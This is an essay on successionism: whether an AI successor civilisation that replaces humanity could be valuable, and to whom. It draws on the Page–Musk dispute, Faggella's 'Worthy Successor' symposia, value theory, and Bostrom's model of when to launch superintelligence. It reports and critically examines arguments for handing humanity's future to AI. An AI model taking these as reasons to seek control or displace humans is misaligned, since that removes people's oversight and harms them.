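# Whether humans can judge the value of a superintelligent successor

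## The question and where it arose

A superintelligent successor is an AI far more capable than any human, or a civilisation descended from such an AI, that takes humanity's place. Some people think such a successor could be a good thing even if no humans were left to enjoy it. Others find the idea monstrous, or doubt that it makes sense. Much of the quarrel is about what "value" means here, including for whom a successor would be valuable and by whose standard. Transhumanists argued over this on their mailing lists between 1998 and 2000, and it returned as a public dispute in 2025 and 2026.

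### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in the late 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted humans at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to dealing with people and showing wisdom in general. A program that only beats everyone at chess falls well short of this. The definition leaves open what the mind is made of. If wisdom includes good judgement about what is worth doing, a superintelligence would have more of it than whoever tries to assess it, which makes the assessment awkward.

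The term now also has a looser official usage. In late September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On 4 October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, announced that he preferred the new term, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*. An ordinary chatbot counts as Super Intelligence under this usage, but the question about successors concerns only the older and much narrower sense.

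*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom 2003) describes a posthuman as a being with vastly greater capacities than present humans have. Most of its examples are altered people: humans who live far longer, think better, or have had their minds copied into a computer. An earlier *FAQ*, which transhumanists drafted on a mailing list in July 1998, called a posthuman a "human successor" and allowed that it might be completely synthetic. So a posthuman may begin as a person or as a machine. This difference matters here because someone who hopes to become posthuman has a personal stake in how posthuman life goes, although Bostrom concedes that a radically changed being might no longer be the same person. Nobody alive today would become a successor that began as an AI.

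Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, formally defines it as both a movement and a field of study. The movement affirms that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and by enhancing their intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The field of study covers the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. Neither part of the definition requires anyone to want humans gone. In 2003 Bostrom wanted as many living people as possible to get the chance to become posthuman, and objected to a new posthuman population taking their place. People who would accept or welcome AI as humanity's replacement are now called successionists.

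### People who ask it

The best-known exchange on the subject took place between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then its chief executive, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report that drew on interviews with two of the guests, Page described a future in which humans would merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best winning. Musk said that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

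Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives a fuller account of the argument in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* and puts the party in 2013. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since this would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that nobody should let it go out. Page thought this sentimental and asked why consciousness in a machine, if it were possible, would not be just as valuable. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

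Musk told the story again in April 2026, to the jury in his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI. He placed the meeting in 2015 and testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him that name, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He had a motive to tell it this way, because his case rested on the charitable purpose for which he and others had founded OpenAI. The accounts all include the insult but differ on the year and the wording, and Musk is a party to the quarrel, so Page's argument is best treated as reported rather than confirmed.

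If Isaacson has the exchange right, Page and Musk partly agreed, since both spoke of consciousness as something that could be valuable. Musk thought it mattered whose consciousness it was, and Page saw no reason why it should. Page's point also depended on the machines being conscious, so it offers no reassurance about machines that surpass humans but are not conscious.

In 2025, ten years after the party, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher with views like those attributed to Page, held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion. According to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines the moral aim of advanced AI as creating an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself".

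Faggella held another invitation-only symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Some guests were transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of humanity going, and one biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. A researcher from a large AI company said over drinks that he could accept humans not surviving, since AI systems had learned from human text and the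 human spirit would in some sense live on in them. Samuel, who thinks value is always value to someone, was appalled.

It is hard to say how many people hold such views. Samuel reports in Vox that successionism is no longer a fringe position. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, newly arrived in San Francisco, has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. Even so, Teslo (2026) judges the position neither popular nor common in *Handing over humanity*. Both writers rely on conversations, and a private event about worthy successors will attract people who like the idea. But the laboratory staff who attended show that some people building AI are interested in it.

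Musk seemed to change sides in October 2026. For years he had compared humans to a bootloader, a small program that runs when a computer is switched on and prepares the machine for its main program. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately looking more probable. In April 2025 he wrote that this increasingly appeared to be the case. In her March 2026 Arena Magazine essay *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis sets the two posts side by side and asks whether Musk had given up. On 5 October 2026, he posted that propagating super intelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

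Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions, including one from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo also concluded that Musk had accepted the possibility. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) gave a milder reading, reporting that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success and still had concerns about AI safety.

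The post is one sentence long and does not mention human extinction. Musk was replying to someone who had pointed out that he was already calling the technology "SI" in 2014, so the talk that day was partly about the new official name. But his return to the bootloader image suggests that he meant superintelligence in the old sense. The image leaves the fate of humans open. As Arena Magazine explains, a bootloader is not necessarily deleted once the main program has loaded, though it no longer does anything. More basically, the post calls the outcome a success without indicating whose success it would be. When a computer starts up properly, the user benefits and the bootloader gets nothing. If humans are the bootloader, it is unclear who the user would be.

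### A test case

Suppose that, some centuries from now, a civilisation of digital minds occupies the Earth and many other places. All of the minds descend from a single AI, and no humans are left. The minds report that their lives are excellent, far better than any recorded human life. They spend nearly all their time on one activity, and no human could understand what it is or why anyone would care about it.

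The scenario doesn't specify how humans disappeared. If someone killed them, that was a terrible wrong, however well things went afterwards. The question here is what the successor civilisation is worth now that it exists. Since no humans remain to judge it, someone alive today has to judge it in advance.

There is an argument behind the strange activity. Chimpanzees lack the mental equipment to understand human ambitions, philosophies or the subtleties of human relationships, and Bostrom suggests that present humans may be in the same position relative to posthumans. Posthuman concepts may be expressible in human language, but humans might still lack the brainpower to grasp them, just as they cannot picture a 200-dimensional hypersphere or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. A patient explanation from the minds would therefore not solve the problem, any more than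 explaining parliamentary democracy would help a chimpanzee.

In one variant of the case, the minds behave the same way and give the same glowing reports but feel nothing, so it is doubtful whether anybody's life is going well. In a second variant, the minds are as first described, but humans live on beside them. This resembles what some people in San Francisco now call handover, in which humans give an AI the final say over humanity's future. Teslo describes the humans in such a world as comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. Because humans are still present, one can at least ask what the successor does for them.

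There are four main candidates for how to measure the worth of this civilisation.

- By human benefit: the civilisation has value only so far as it makes human lives go better, which in the original case leaves it with little or nothing to its credit.
- By human values: what counts is whether it contains the things that humans care about, such as knowledge or kindness or joy, whether or not any human is there to have them.
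- By a standard that belongs to no one: some things are good outright, and the civilisation is worth as much as it contains of them, whatever humans or the minds themselves may think.
- By its own values: the minds' way of life can be good or bad only by the standard that the minds themselves hold.

People can reach different verdicts on the same facts depending on whether they judge by human values or by the minds' own. Someone using human values might admire the minds' happiness but have no idea what to make of the activity, while someone using the minds' values would consider the activity the most important thing in the minds' world.

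### Two other questions

People easily confuse the question of what a successor would be worth with the question of what a superintelligent AI would do. In the quarrel by the swimming pool, as Metz and colleagues describe it, Musk objected to Page's vision by predicting that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page accused him of bias. Musk's claim was about the future and Page's was about what matters, and either man could have been right about one question and wrong about the other. Forecasters still disagree. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone, and the essayist Scott Alexander has challenged him to debate the danger, as Torres recounts. The test case fixes the facts in advance, including whether the minds feel anything, which might be very hard to find out in real life.

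Who should hold power is a separate question. Alexander has written that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were the right ones. One could agree with him and still think the AI was only a useful instrument, with no worth of its own. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such an arrangement, or where most of humanity would get to consent to it. That objection would still apply if the AI's civilisation turned out to be magnificent. Many beings have lives worth living but no claim to decide the future of life, yet Faggella's definition of a worthy successor combines the questions of worth and power, because its test of worth is whether people would want the AI to decide that future.

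## Three meanings of "value for"

In Vox, Sigal Samuel complains that the successionists call an AI successor more valuable than humanity without saying to whom. The question is fair, but "valuable to" has at least three meanings. A vaccine is valuable to a baby as a beneficiary, because it makes the baby's life go better even though the baby has no opinion about it. A box of old letters is valuable to a widower as a valuer, because he cares about it. And a cave painting that nobody has found yet may be valuable by an art historian's standard, meaning the set of values the historian judges by.

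These meanings can be combined in one sentence: *x is good for b, as judged by v, under standard s*. Here x is the thing being judged, b is the beneficiary, v is the valuer and s is the standard. In daily life, one person is often both the beneficiary and the valuer, and also supplies the standard. Someone who enjoys a sandwich benefits from it and judges it by their own taste, so there is no need to ask what "good for" means. When people care about somebody else, the same person no longer fills all three roles.

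### Filling in the schema

| Case | x | b | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who cares about a child | the child's happiness | the child | the parent | the parent's idea of a good childhood |
| A bequest to protect whales | the protection | whales | the woman who made the will | her view of what matters about whales |
| The digital minds, seen from today | their civilisation | the minds | someone alive now | that person's values |
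| The digital minds, seen by themselves | their civilisation | the minds | the minds | the minds' values |

The child is the beneficiary, even though the parent probably gets pleasure from the child's happiness. Most parents would refuse a pill that gave them the same pleasure while the child stayed miserable, because they want the child's life to go well. Parent and child may also disagree about what a good life is, as when a teenager wants to leave school. They then differ over s, while b stays the same.

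The woman who left money for whales will be dead when her trustees spend it, so she won't benefit, and the whales will never know about the will. Her standard still matters because it determines who benefits. If she cared about how whales' lives go, the beneficiaries are individual whales. If she wanted whale species to survive, it is less clear who benefits. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), a summary of her book on duties to animals, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that it is a mistake to equate the good of a species with the good of its members. Trustees who kept the last few whales alive in small tanks might save the species while making every whale miserable.

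For the digital minds, b depends on the version of the story. If the minds feel nothing, there may be no beneficiary. If humans live on beside them, humans may be beneficiaries too.

The four candidate measures of the civilisation's worth differ in whether they fix the beneficiary (b) or the standard (s). The human-benefit measure restricts b to humans. The other three fix s, which would be human values, the minds' own values, or a standard that belongs to no one. Judging by human values leaves b open, so a human can count the minds' happiness in the civilisation's favour. None of the four measures depends directly on who is judging (v). People tend to assume that the judge must also supply the standard or be the one who benefits, and Samuel's argument is easiest to accept on that assumption.

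### Samuel's argument

Samuel is answering people who think humans should accept obliteration if a more valuable species can take their place. She replies that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". Her remarks take up a few lines of a sidebar, and one can spell them out like this:

1. Value is always value to someone.
2. The ones asking what a successor is worth are humans.
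3. So a successor's value is its value to humans.

If "value to" means benefit, the first premise is that nothing is good unless it makes somebody's life go better. Believers in absolute good reject that, but even if it is true, the second premise is irrelevant. When a vet asks whether a drug is good for a dog, the drug has to benefit the dog, not the vet. To reach the conclusion, Samuel would need humans to be the only beings whose lives can go better or worse, but in the test case the minds' lives go very well.

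If "value to" refers to the valuer, the first premise means that nothing has value unless someone values it, which many philosophers accept. The second premise is also true, at least today. But it follows only that when humans are the valuers, a successor has whatever value they place on it, and humans value many things that do them no good, such as the whale bequest.

On the remaining reading, every judgement of value uses some standard, and humans use human ones. This is hard to deny, but it settles very little because humans don't share one standard. At the New York symposium, Faggella described humanity as a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. He asked whether people should let AI take over if it could spread the flame much further and create kinds of bliss that humans could never dream of. Faggella's standard is as human as Samuel's. If he uses it to rank the successor above humanity,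 pointing out that the standard is human will not change the ranking.

So the argument supports the human-benefit measure only if the meaning of "value to" shifts from what humans care about to what does humans good. Samuel may mean only that there is no cosmic ranking of species, and that anyone who calls a successor more valuable should say for whom and by what standard. That demand is reasonable, but Faggella could meet most of it. He could say that the bliss would be good for the minds that felt it, and that he values it by a standard that puts consciousness first. He would have more trouble with the "forms of moral value" that he also expects AI to create, since he leaves open what they are and whether anyone would be better off for them.

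### Valuing what does one no good

Environmental philosophers had a similar argument about nature in the 1990s. Some critics held that if all value comes from human attitudes, forests and fish can be valuable only as means to human ends. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, replied that these critics confused the source of value with its object, because humans can have attitudes about anything, even if those attitudes are the only source of value.

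O'Neill makes the case with emotivism, the theory that moral statements express approval or disapproval and state no facts. Few theories tie value more closely to the valuer. Yet he points out that an emotivist can approve of a world without poverty for her great-grandchildren, of rain forests that exist after humans are extinct, or even of a possible world in which humans never existed.

If value comes from human attitudes, the last man on Earth seems to do nothing wrong when he destroys a rain forest as his final act, because no one will be left to value it. O'Neill answers this objection by arguing that people can have attitudes about things that happen at other times. Someone alive today can deplore what the last man does, just as a parent can care about a child's life after the parent's own death. Likewise, no human will be left to admire or dislike the digital minds, but humans can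 admire or dislike them now.

Someone could also believe that value doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and that only human lives have it. So knowing where a person thinks value comes from isn't enough to tell whether they will count the minds.

O'Neill also defends a stronger claim, that natural things have value independently of human valuations. But he denies that such value obliges humans to do anything. He thinks a defender of nature must still show that nature contributes to human well-being. Samuel's side could fall back on a similar position, granting that the minds' civilisation would be valuable but denying that its value gives humans a reason to build it. That claim is about what humans ought to do, and it would need a separate argument.

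The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, accepts that value depends on valuers: "If there were no valuing subjects, nothing would be valuable." He regards "value" as a verb first and a noun second. Yet he also thinks that nature has intrinsic value, because people can value it for its own sake. His example is Edwin Pister, a California state biologist who fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish, from farm businesses that were pumping away its groundwater. Pister's side won in the US Supreme Court. Colleagues kept asking him what good the fish was. For years he tried to name a use, such as what doctors might learn from its kidneys, which cope with very salty water. Eventually he responded by asking his colleagues what good they were.

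Pister's reply is effective because most people think they have some worth beyond their usefulness. It exposes an assumption in his colleagues' question, that a thing is good only if it is good for humans, but it doesn't prove that a fish has such worth too.

### The argument turned round

Digital minds could ask humanity the same question Pister's colleagues asked, and Samuel's premises would not help humanity answer it. The minds could argue that value is always value to someone, that they are the ones asking, and that humanity's value is therefore its value to them. By this argument, humanity would be worth nothing if they had no use or affection for humans. The argument has the same form as Samuel's, and its premises are as true when a digital mind states them as hers are when she does.

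Korsgaard has defended the idea behind the first premise at length. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she calls value "tethered", meaning that nothing can be important without being important to some creature, or good without being good for some creature. She uses this against people who say that humans are more important than other animals. A review of her 2018 book, *Fellow Creatures*, gives the example that coffee matters because it matters to humans, and acorns matter because they matter to squirrels. In the same way, humans matter to humans and squirrels matter to squirrels. Korsgaard concludes that there is no standpoint from which to ask which of them matters more absolutely. She doesn't conclude that they matter equally, since that would also be a ranking.

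In the case of a successor, "humanity is valuable to humans" and "the civilisation is valuable to the minds" can therefore both be true. They conflict only if someone drops the "to" and treats one of them as a judgement about whether humanity or the civilisation should exist. Samuel's premise counts against Faggella if Faggella ranks AI above humanity on a cosmic scale, but it counts equally against anyone who ranks humanity above AI on that scale.

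For Korsgaard, humans could be more important than other animals only if human good mattered more even from the animals' own point of view. She thinks only a belief that human good is the purpose of the world could make that plausible. A successionist who accepts tethered value would similarly have to show that the successor's flourishing is best even from the point of view of the humans it replaces. Faggella seems to aim at this in his definition of a worthy successor, which requires that people would gladly let the AI take over. But people can gladly accept what does them no good, as the woman with the whale bequest did. Their consent would show that they value the successor, but not that they benefit from it.

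### A good what?

Samuel thinks "valuable" is incomplete unless we say who something is valuable for. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" is incomplete without a noun. If one person sees from far off that something is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not find out that it is a good car in the same way, by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car. "Big" works like "good" here, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that a thing can only be a good or bad so-and-so, never just good or bad.

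Some nouns are too general to set a standard for what counts as good. Geach's example is "event". Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living creature, good for him as a man who hoped to be worshipped as a god, and either a good or a bad act by his killers. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good event. In his view, it would be just as senseless to ask whether humanity's replacement by AI would be a good event. One could still ask whether it was a bad fate for a species or a wicked act by the people who built the AI, and the answers could differ.

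"Successor" provides more of a standard for judging goodness than "event" does, but that standard is hard to apply to humanity. A good successor to a head teacher is someone who runs the school well. Judging a successor to humanity in the same way would require knowing what humanity's job is, and it isn't clear that humanity has one.

Geach's missing noun is also different from Samuel's missing person. Geach held that once it is clear what an A is, what counts as a good A "does not depend upon people's tastes". A man who doesn't care about cricket can learn the game and recognise a good pitch for batting, and a commando leader can pick out good burglars for a mission without approving of burglary. In both cases the valuer applies a standard he doesn't hold, so the schema needs separate places for v and s. A human might likewise be able to say that the digital minds are doing their strange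 activity well without seeing any point in it, but would first have to understand the activity. Geach notes that someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for (they measure humidity) doesn't really know what "a good hygrometer" means, and can only go and find out. In the test case, humans don't understand the activity and have no way to learn what it is.

In *Geach on 'Good'*, Charles Pigden thinks that Geach went too far. A nuclear missile can be a very good missile, and many people would still call it bad. They don't mean that it is a bad missile, or even a bad artefact. Either "artefact" is, like "event", too empty a word to set a standard, or the standard is how well the thing works, and the missile works very well. Pigden's example is convincing, and a successor could easily be superb at everything it does and still be a bad thing to have made.

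Pigden's own view is that calling something good, with or without a noun, means that it meets certain requirements, and the context shows which. Calling a counter-revolution a good thing from the financiers' point of view means that it gave them what they required. Pigden also imagines being shipwrecked on a distant planet, where something unknown keeps him supplied with wholesome food. He can call it good from his own point of view without knowing whether it is a human, an animal or an intelligent cactus. Humans living beside the digital minds might be in much the same position, well fed by something they don't understand. They could say it was good for them, but they would know very little about whether it met any other requirements.

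### One place or two

Geach worked with the grammar of "good", while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used functions, mathematical rules that take one or more inputs and return an output. His essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) starts with old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Fred, the artist, sees nothing odd in the monster's choice. He reasons that human women have soft skin instead of slimy scales, and that even an alien is smart enough to prefer that.

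Sexiness is a function with two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, so a different admirer can give a different result. Fred treats it as having only one input, the woman, and doesn't notice the missing one because his own brain always fills it in. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is really on the left or the right side of the road without mentioning which way anyone is driving. Calling either a successor or humans simply "more valuable" may repeat Fred's mistake.

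The essay also offers a reading that Yudkowsky considers equally valid, in which sexiness is a one-input function but each speaker may be using a different one. Fred's function is Sexiness_20934 and the monster's is Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, and a slime mould scores 3 on the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree on all these numbers. They still want different things, but they no longer disagree about a fact. Neither function's definition refers to Fred or the monster. Fred's use of the first function is a fact about him, but the woman's score on it would be the same if he had never been born.

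The programming technique called currying links the two readings. A function that adds two numbers can take the number 2 first and return a new function that adds 2 to any number. In the same way, "valuable" can take a valuer first and return a fixed standard, which one can then apply to anything.

Suppose that the digital minds' civilisation scores 20 on some human's standard and 95 on the minds' own. If "valuable" means valuable by the standard of whoever exists to judge, then once humans are gone only the minds' standard applies, and the civilisation scores 95. If the word is fixed to the human's standard, the score stays at 20 after the last human dies. Both usages are consistent, but two people may use different ones without noticing. One may then say that value will vanish with humanity and the other that there will be more of it than ever, even if they agree about everything that will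 happen.

Holding the standard fixed does not show that it is the right standard. If the score of 20 reflects only people's failure to understand the activity, a better-informed person with the same basic values might give a very different score.

The magazine cover also shows why the two-place function is not enough for the question about successors. The function records who admires whom, but not whose life goes better. The monster values the woman enough to carry her off, which does her no good. Korsgaard makes the same point with a farmer who values the life of his cow. The cow's life may be good from the farmer's point of view without being good for the cow.

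### Relations and relativism

Even if value is always value to someone, humans and digital minds need not each have their own truth about it. Oats are good for horses, and this is true whether the speaker is a person who hates horses or a digital mind that has read about them. The goodness is a relation between oats and horses, just as being taller is a relation between two people, and relations can be matters of fact.

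Relativism about value is the view that the truth of a value judgement varies with the standard of whoever makes it, and that no standard is more correct than any other. In the schema, relativism concerns s, while relational value concerns b. Someone can accept that everything good is good for somebody and still think there is a right answer about what is good for whom. The philosopher Nicholas Agar's claim that what one species properly values may lack value for another goes further than this.

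The standard still matters, because people can disagree about whether health, pleasure or getting what one wants makes a life go better. Eating oats mostly gives a horse all three, so the disagreement rarely shows. It could matter a great deal for the digital minds. They report excellent lives and have what they want, but someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship or knowledge might doubt whether the activity provides either. The doubter and the minds may still both think that one of them is mistaken, so their disagreement doesn't make the matter relative.

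Korsgaard also separates two senses of "good for". In the functional sense, the right petrol is good for a car because it helps the car work, though the car has no point of view from which anything could go well. Rain is good for plants in the same sense. She holds that only beings with conscious selves have a good that might matter morally. If the digital minds feel nothing, electricity is good for them roughly as petrol is good for a car, even if they report being happy. If they feel what they claim to feel, things can be good for them in the sense that applies to people.

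In Korsgaard's account, what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Music is not good for an animal that can't appreciate it, and the animal's life is no worse without it. By the same reasoning, human lives are no worse without the superintelligent minds' activity, and the fact that this activity is useless to humans is not evidence that it is useless to the minds.

Korsgaard denies that tethered value leads to relativism. Some things may be worth bringing about from everyone's point of view, and for her this is all that "absolutely valuable" can mean. In the *Précis* she argues that people already treat their own good as absolutely valuable, just because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Other animals are such creatures too, so people must treat the animals' good the same way. She starts from nearly the same premise as Samuel and concludes that every sentient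 being has moral standing. If her reasoning is sound, it would also cover digital minds with feelings.

But Korsgaard's view doesn't support replacing humanity. She considers a plan to rid nature of cruelty by replacing today's wild animals with gentler ones, and compares it to gentrification, in which one community has to move out so that a more convenient one can move in. The new animals might live better, but the old ones would gain nothing, and she concludes that the exchange "doesn't do anyone any good". A successionist who calls humanity's replacement an improvement has to explain how it can be one when humans are worse off and the new minds would have missed nothing if nobody had built them.

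## Counting only human benefit, or everyone's

Whether humanity's replacement could be an improvement depends partly on whose benefit counts. In her objection, Korsgaard gives no weight to the happiness of minds that nobody has built yet, while other philosophers would count that happiness in full.

The human-benefit measure values a successor only for what it does for human lives. Its living-only version counts the people alive today, and its all-humans version also counts every human still to be born. The impartial count adds up the well-being of all beings, human or not. None of these requires a particular theory of what makes a life go well.

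### Three futures

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the measures differ. Suppose a unit of well-being is worth the same whoever has it, and there are three possible futures.

- In future A, AI remains a tool. The 8 billion people alive today gain 40 units each, and 100 billion later humans have 50 units each.
- In future B, humans share the world with digital minds. The living gain 60 units each, 20 billion later humans have 60 each, and a trillion digital minds have 50 each.
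- In future C, AI replaces humanity. The living gain 10 units each, there are no later humans, and 10 trillion digital minds have 80 units each.

The totals, in billions of units, are as follows.

| Future | Living people only | All humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 5,320 | 5,320 |
| B | 480 | 1,680 | 51,680 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 800,080 |

In B, for example, the living gain 8 billion × 60 = 480 billion units. The later humans add 1,200 billion and the digital minds 50,000 billion.

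B is best for people alive today, followed by A and then C. A is best for all humans, followed by B and then C. C is best on the impartial count, followed by B and then A, which reverses the order for all humans.

C wins the impartial count because it has 10 trillion minds. Each has 80 units, only a third more than each of the later humans in B. With 50 billion minds instead, C would total 4,080 billion units and come last on all three measures.

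Adding up benefits rather than averaging them is also a choice. The average human has 60 units in B, about 49 in A and 10 in C, so someone who cares about how well the average human life goes would rank B above A. If the digital minds count too, C still ranks first when benefits are averaged.

Suppose that the digital minds feel nothing and so have no well-being. The impartial count then gives the same totals as the all-humans version, and C drops from first place to last. The human-benefit totals don't change, because they never included the minds. The human-benefit measure therefore has the practical advantage that people can use it without knowing whether a machine can feel.

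Someone who counts impartially does need to know whether the minds feel. If unsure, they could multiply the minds' well-being by the probability *p* that they feel. C's expected total is then 80 + 800,000*p*, which is higher than A's 5,320 if *p* exceeds about 0.66%, or roughly 1 in 150. By this method, even a person who is 99% sure that the minds feel nothing would have to prefer C. One could accept this or take it as a reason to distrust the multiplication.

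### Why count only humans?

Brad Carson told the New York symposium that AI could be just a tool, which is the most familiar reason for the human-benefit measure. On this view, people build AI and pay for it to get something out of it, so they should judge it by what they get. That is a sensible way to judge a product, but why people make something doesn't settle what it is worth if it can feel. If a couple has a child because they need help on the farm, the child's happiness still matters apart from the help. The tool view gives no reason to ignore an AI's feelings if it has any, and if it has none, the impartial count adds nothing to the tool view.

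A successor might also benefit humans in ways unrelated to tools. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give human lives more meaning. One of his reasons is that they could provide what he calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives continue in the universe after we die. If he is right, people in future C might gain more than 10 units from knowing that someone will carry on after them. The human-benefit measure would count that gain, but it still would not count the successors' enjoyment of their own lives.

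The person-affecting view gives a more principled reason to leave the digital minds out. On this view, an outcome is better only if it is better for some particular person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." People alive today do worse in C than in B. The 10 trillion minds do well in C, but they don't exist in A or B, so neither of those futures is worse for them than C.

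### Superintelligence as surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies about when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a heart condition, where the patient may die during the operation but has only months to live without it. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine becomes far more advanced. A superintelligence might find a way to stop ageing, or it might kill everybody.

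His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

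People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the best choice is then to wait a little over nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. After that, another year of waiting loses more years of life to ordinary deaths than it saves by reducing the danger. His more elaborate models take into account that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This favors more caution, but in most of these models the best delay is still fairly short.

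The calculation values superintelligence only for its medical benefits. Bostrom leaves out digital minds with moral status, which he classes among the "arcane" considerations, so an AI's own well-being isn't counted. He also leaves out people who will never be born if humanity dies out. He contrasts his approach with an impersonal perspective, which counts all possible future generations and makes extinction a central concern. In future A, his model would leave out the 100 billion later humans, who have 5,000 billion of the 5,320 billion units.

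In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned an impersonal analysis too, but set it aside for future work that might never get done. The paper draws no firm policy conclusion from its model, but the statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, takes it as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The disagreement is partly about whom to count. A 19% chance of human extinction is much harder to accept if the loss includes everyone who might have lived later.

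### People who don't exist yet

A strict person-affecting view conflicts with ordinary duties to future generations. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it implies nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for their sake. Climate policy influences where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two, different policies would have led to entirely different people. Someone living on an overheated planet in 2200 could not complain that a bad policy had made her worse off, because under a better one she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the bad policy has harmed no particular person. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

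Most people would therefore want a weaker view. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving existing people extra weight without ignoring everybody else. Some philosophers accept an asymmetry, in which a future being's misery counts against creating it but its happiness doesn't count in favour. On that view, C's 10 trillion happy minds would be no reason to choose C, but if those minds were miserable, that would be a very strong reason to avoid it.

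The all-humans version of the human-benefit measure handles climate change easily because it counts people who aren't born yet. But its defenders therefore can't use Narveson's slogan against the digital minds. The 100 billion later humans in A don't exist yet either, and would miss nothing if they never did. Anyone who counts them but leaves out the digital minds needs another reason, such as loyalty to one's own species. Nina Panickssery takes this kind of position in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would prefer a future in which human descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and with fewer total "utils", or units of well-being.

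The living-only version is more consistent, but it protects humans only until someone builds the minds. The person-affecting view gives no reason to ignore them after that, because they are then particular beings whose lives can go better or worse. Shulman and Bostrom think that simple utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, would then clearly imply that humans should hand over all their resources and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. A person-affecting thinker who fears this outcome has good reason to object before anyone builds such minds.

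### How much a digital mind could gain

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's losses that utilitarians would seemingly have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think that people may be able to build such beings.

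The simplest reason is that digital minds might need less energy than humans. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Copying software takes moments, so a small population could quickly become enormous. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans and fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

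Their lives could be more pleasant, too. People stop enjoying food when they are full, and most other human pleasures fade with repetition, but a designer could leave out these limits. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think pleasures could be much stronger than any humans experience. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal can increase its number of offspring nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, but a designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst human agonies.

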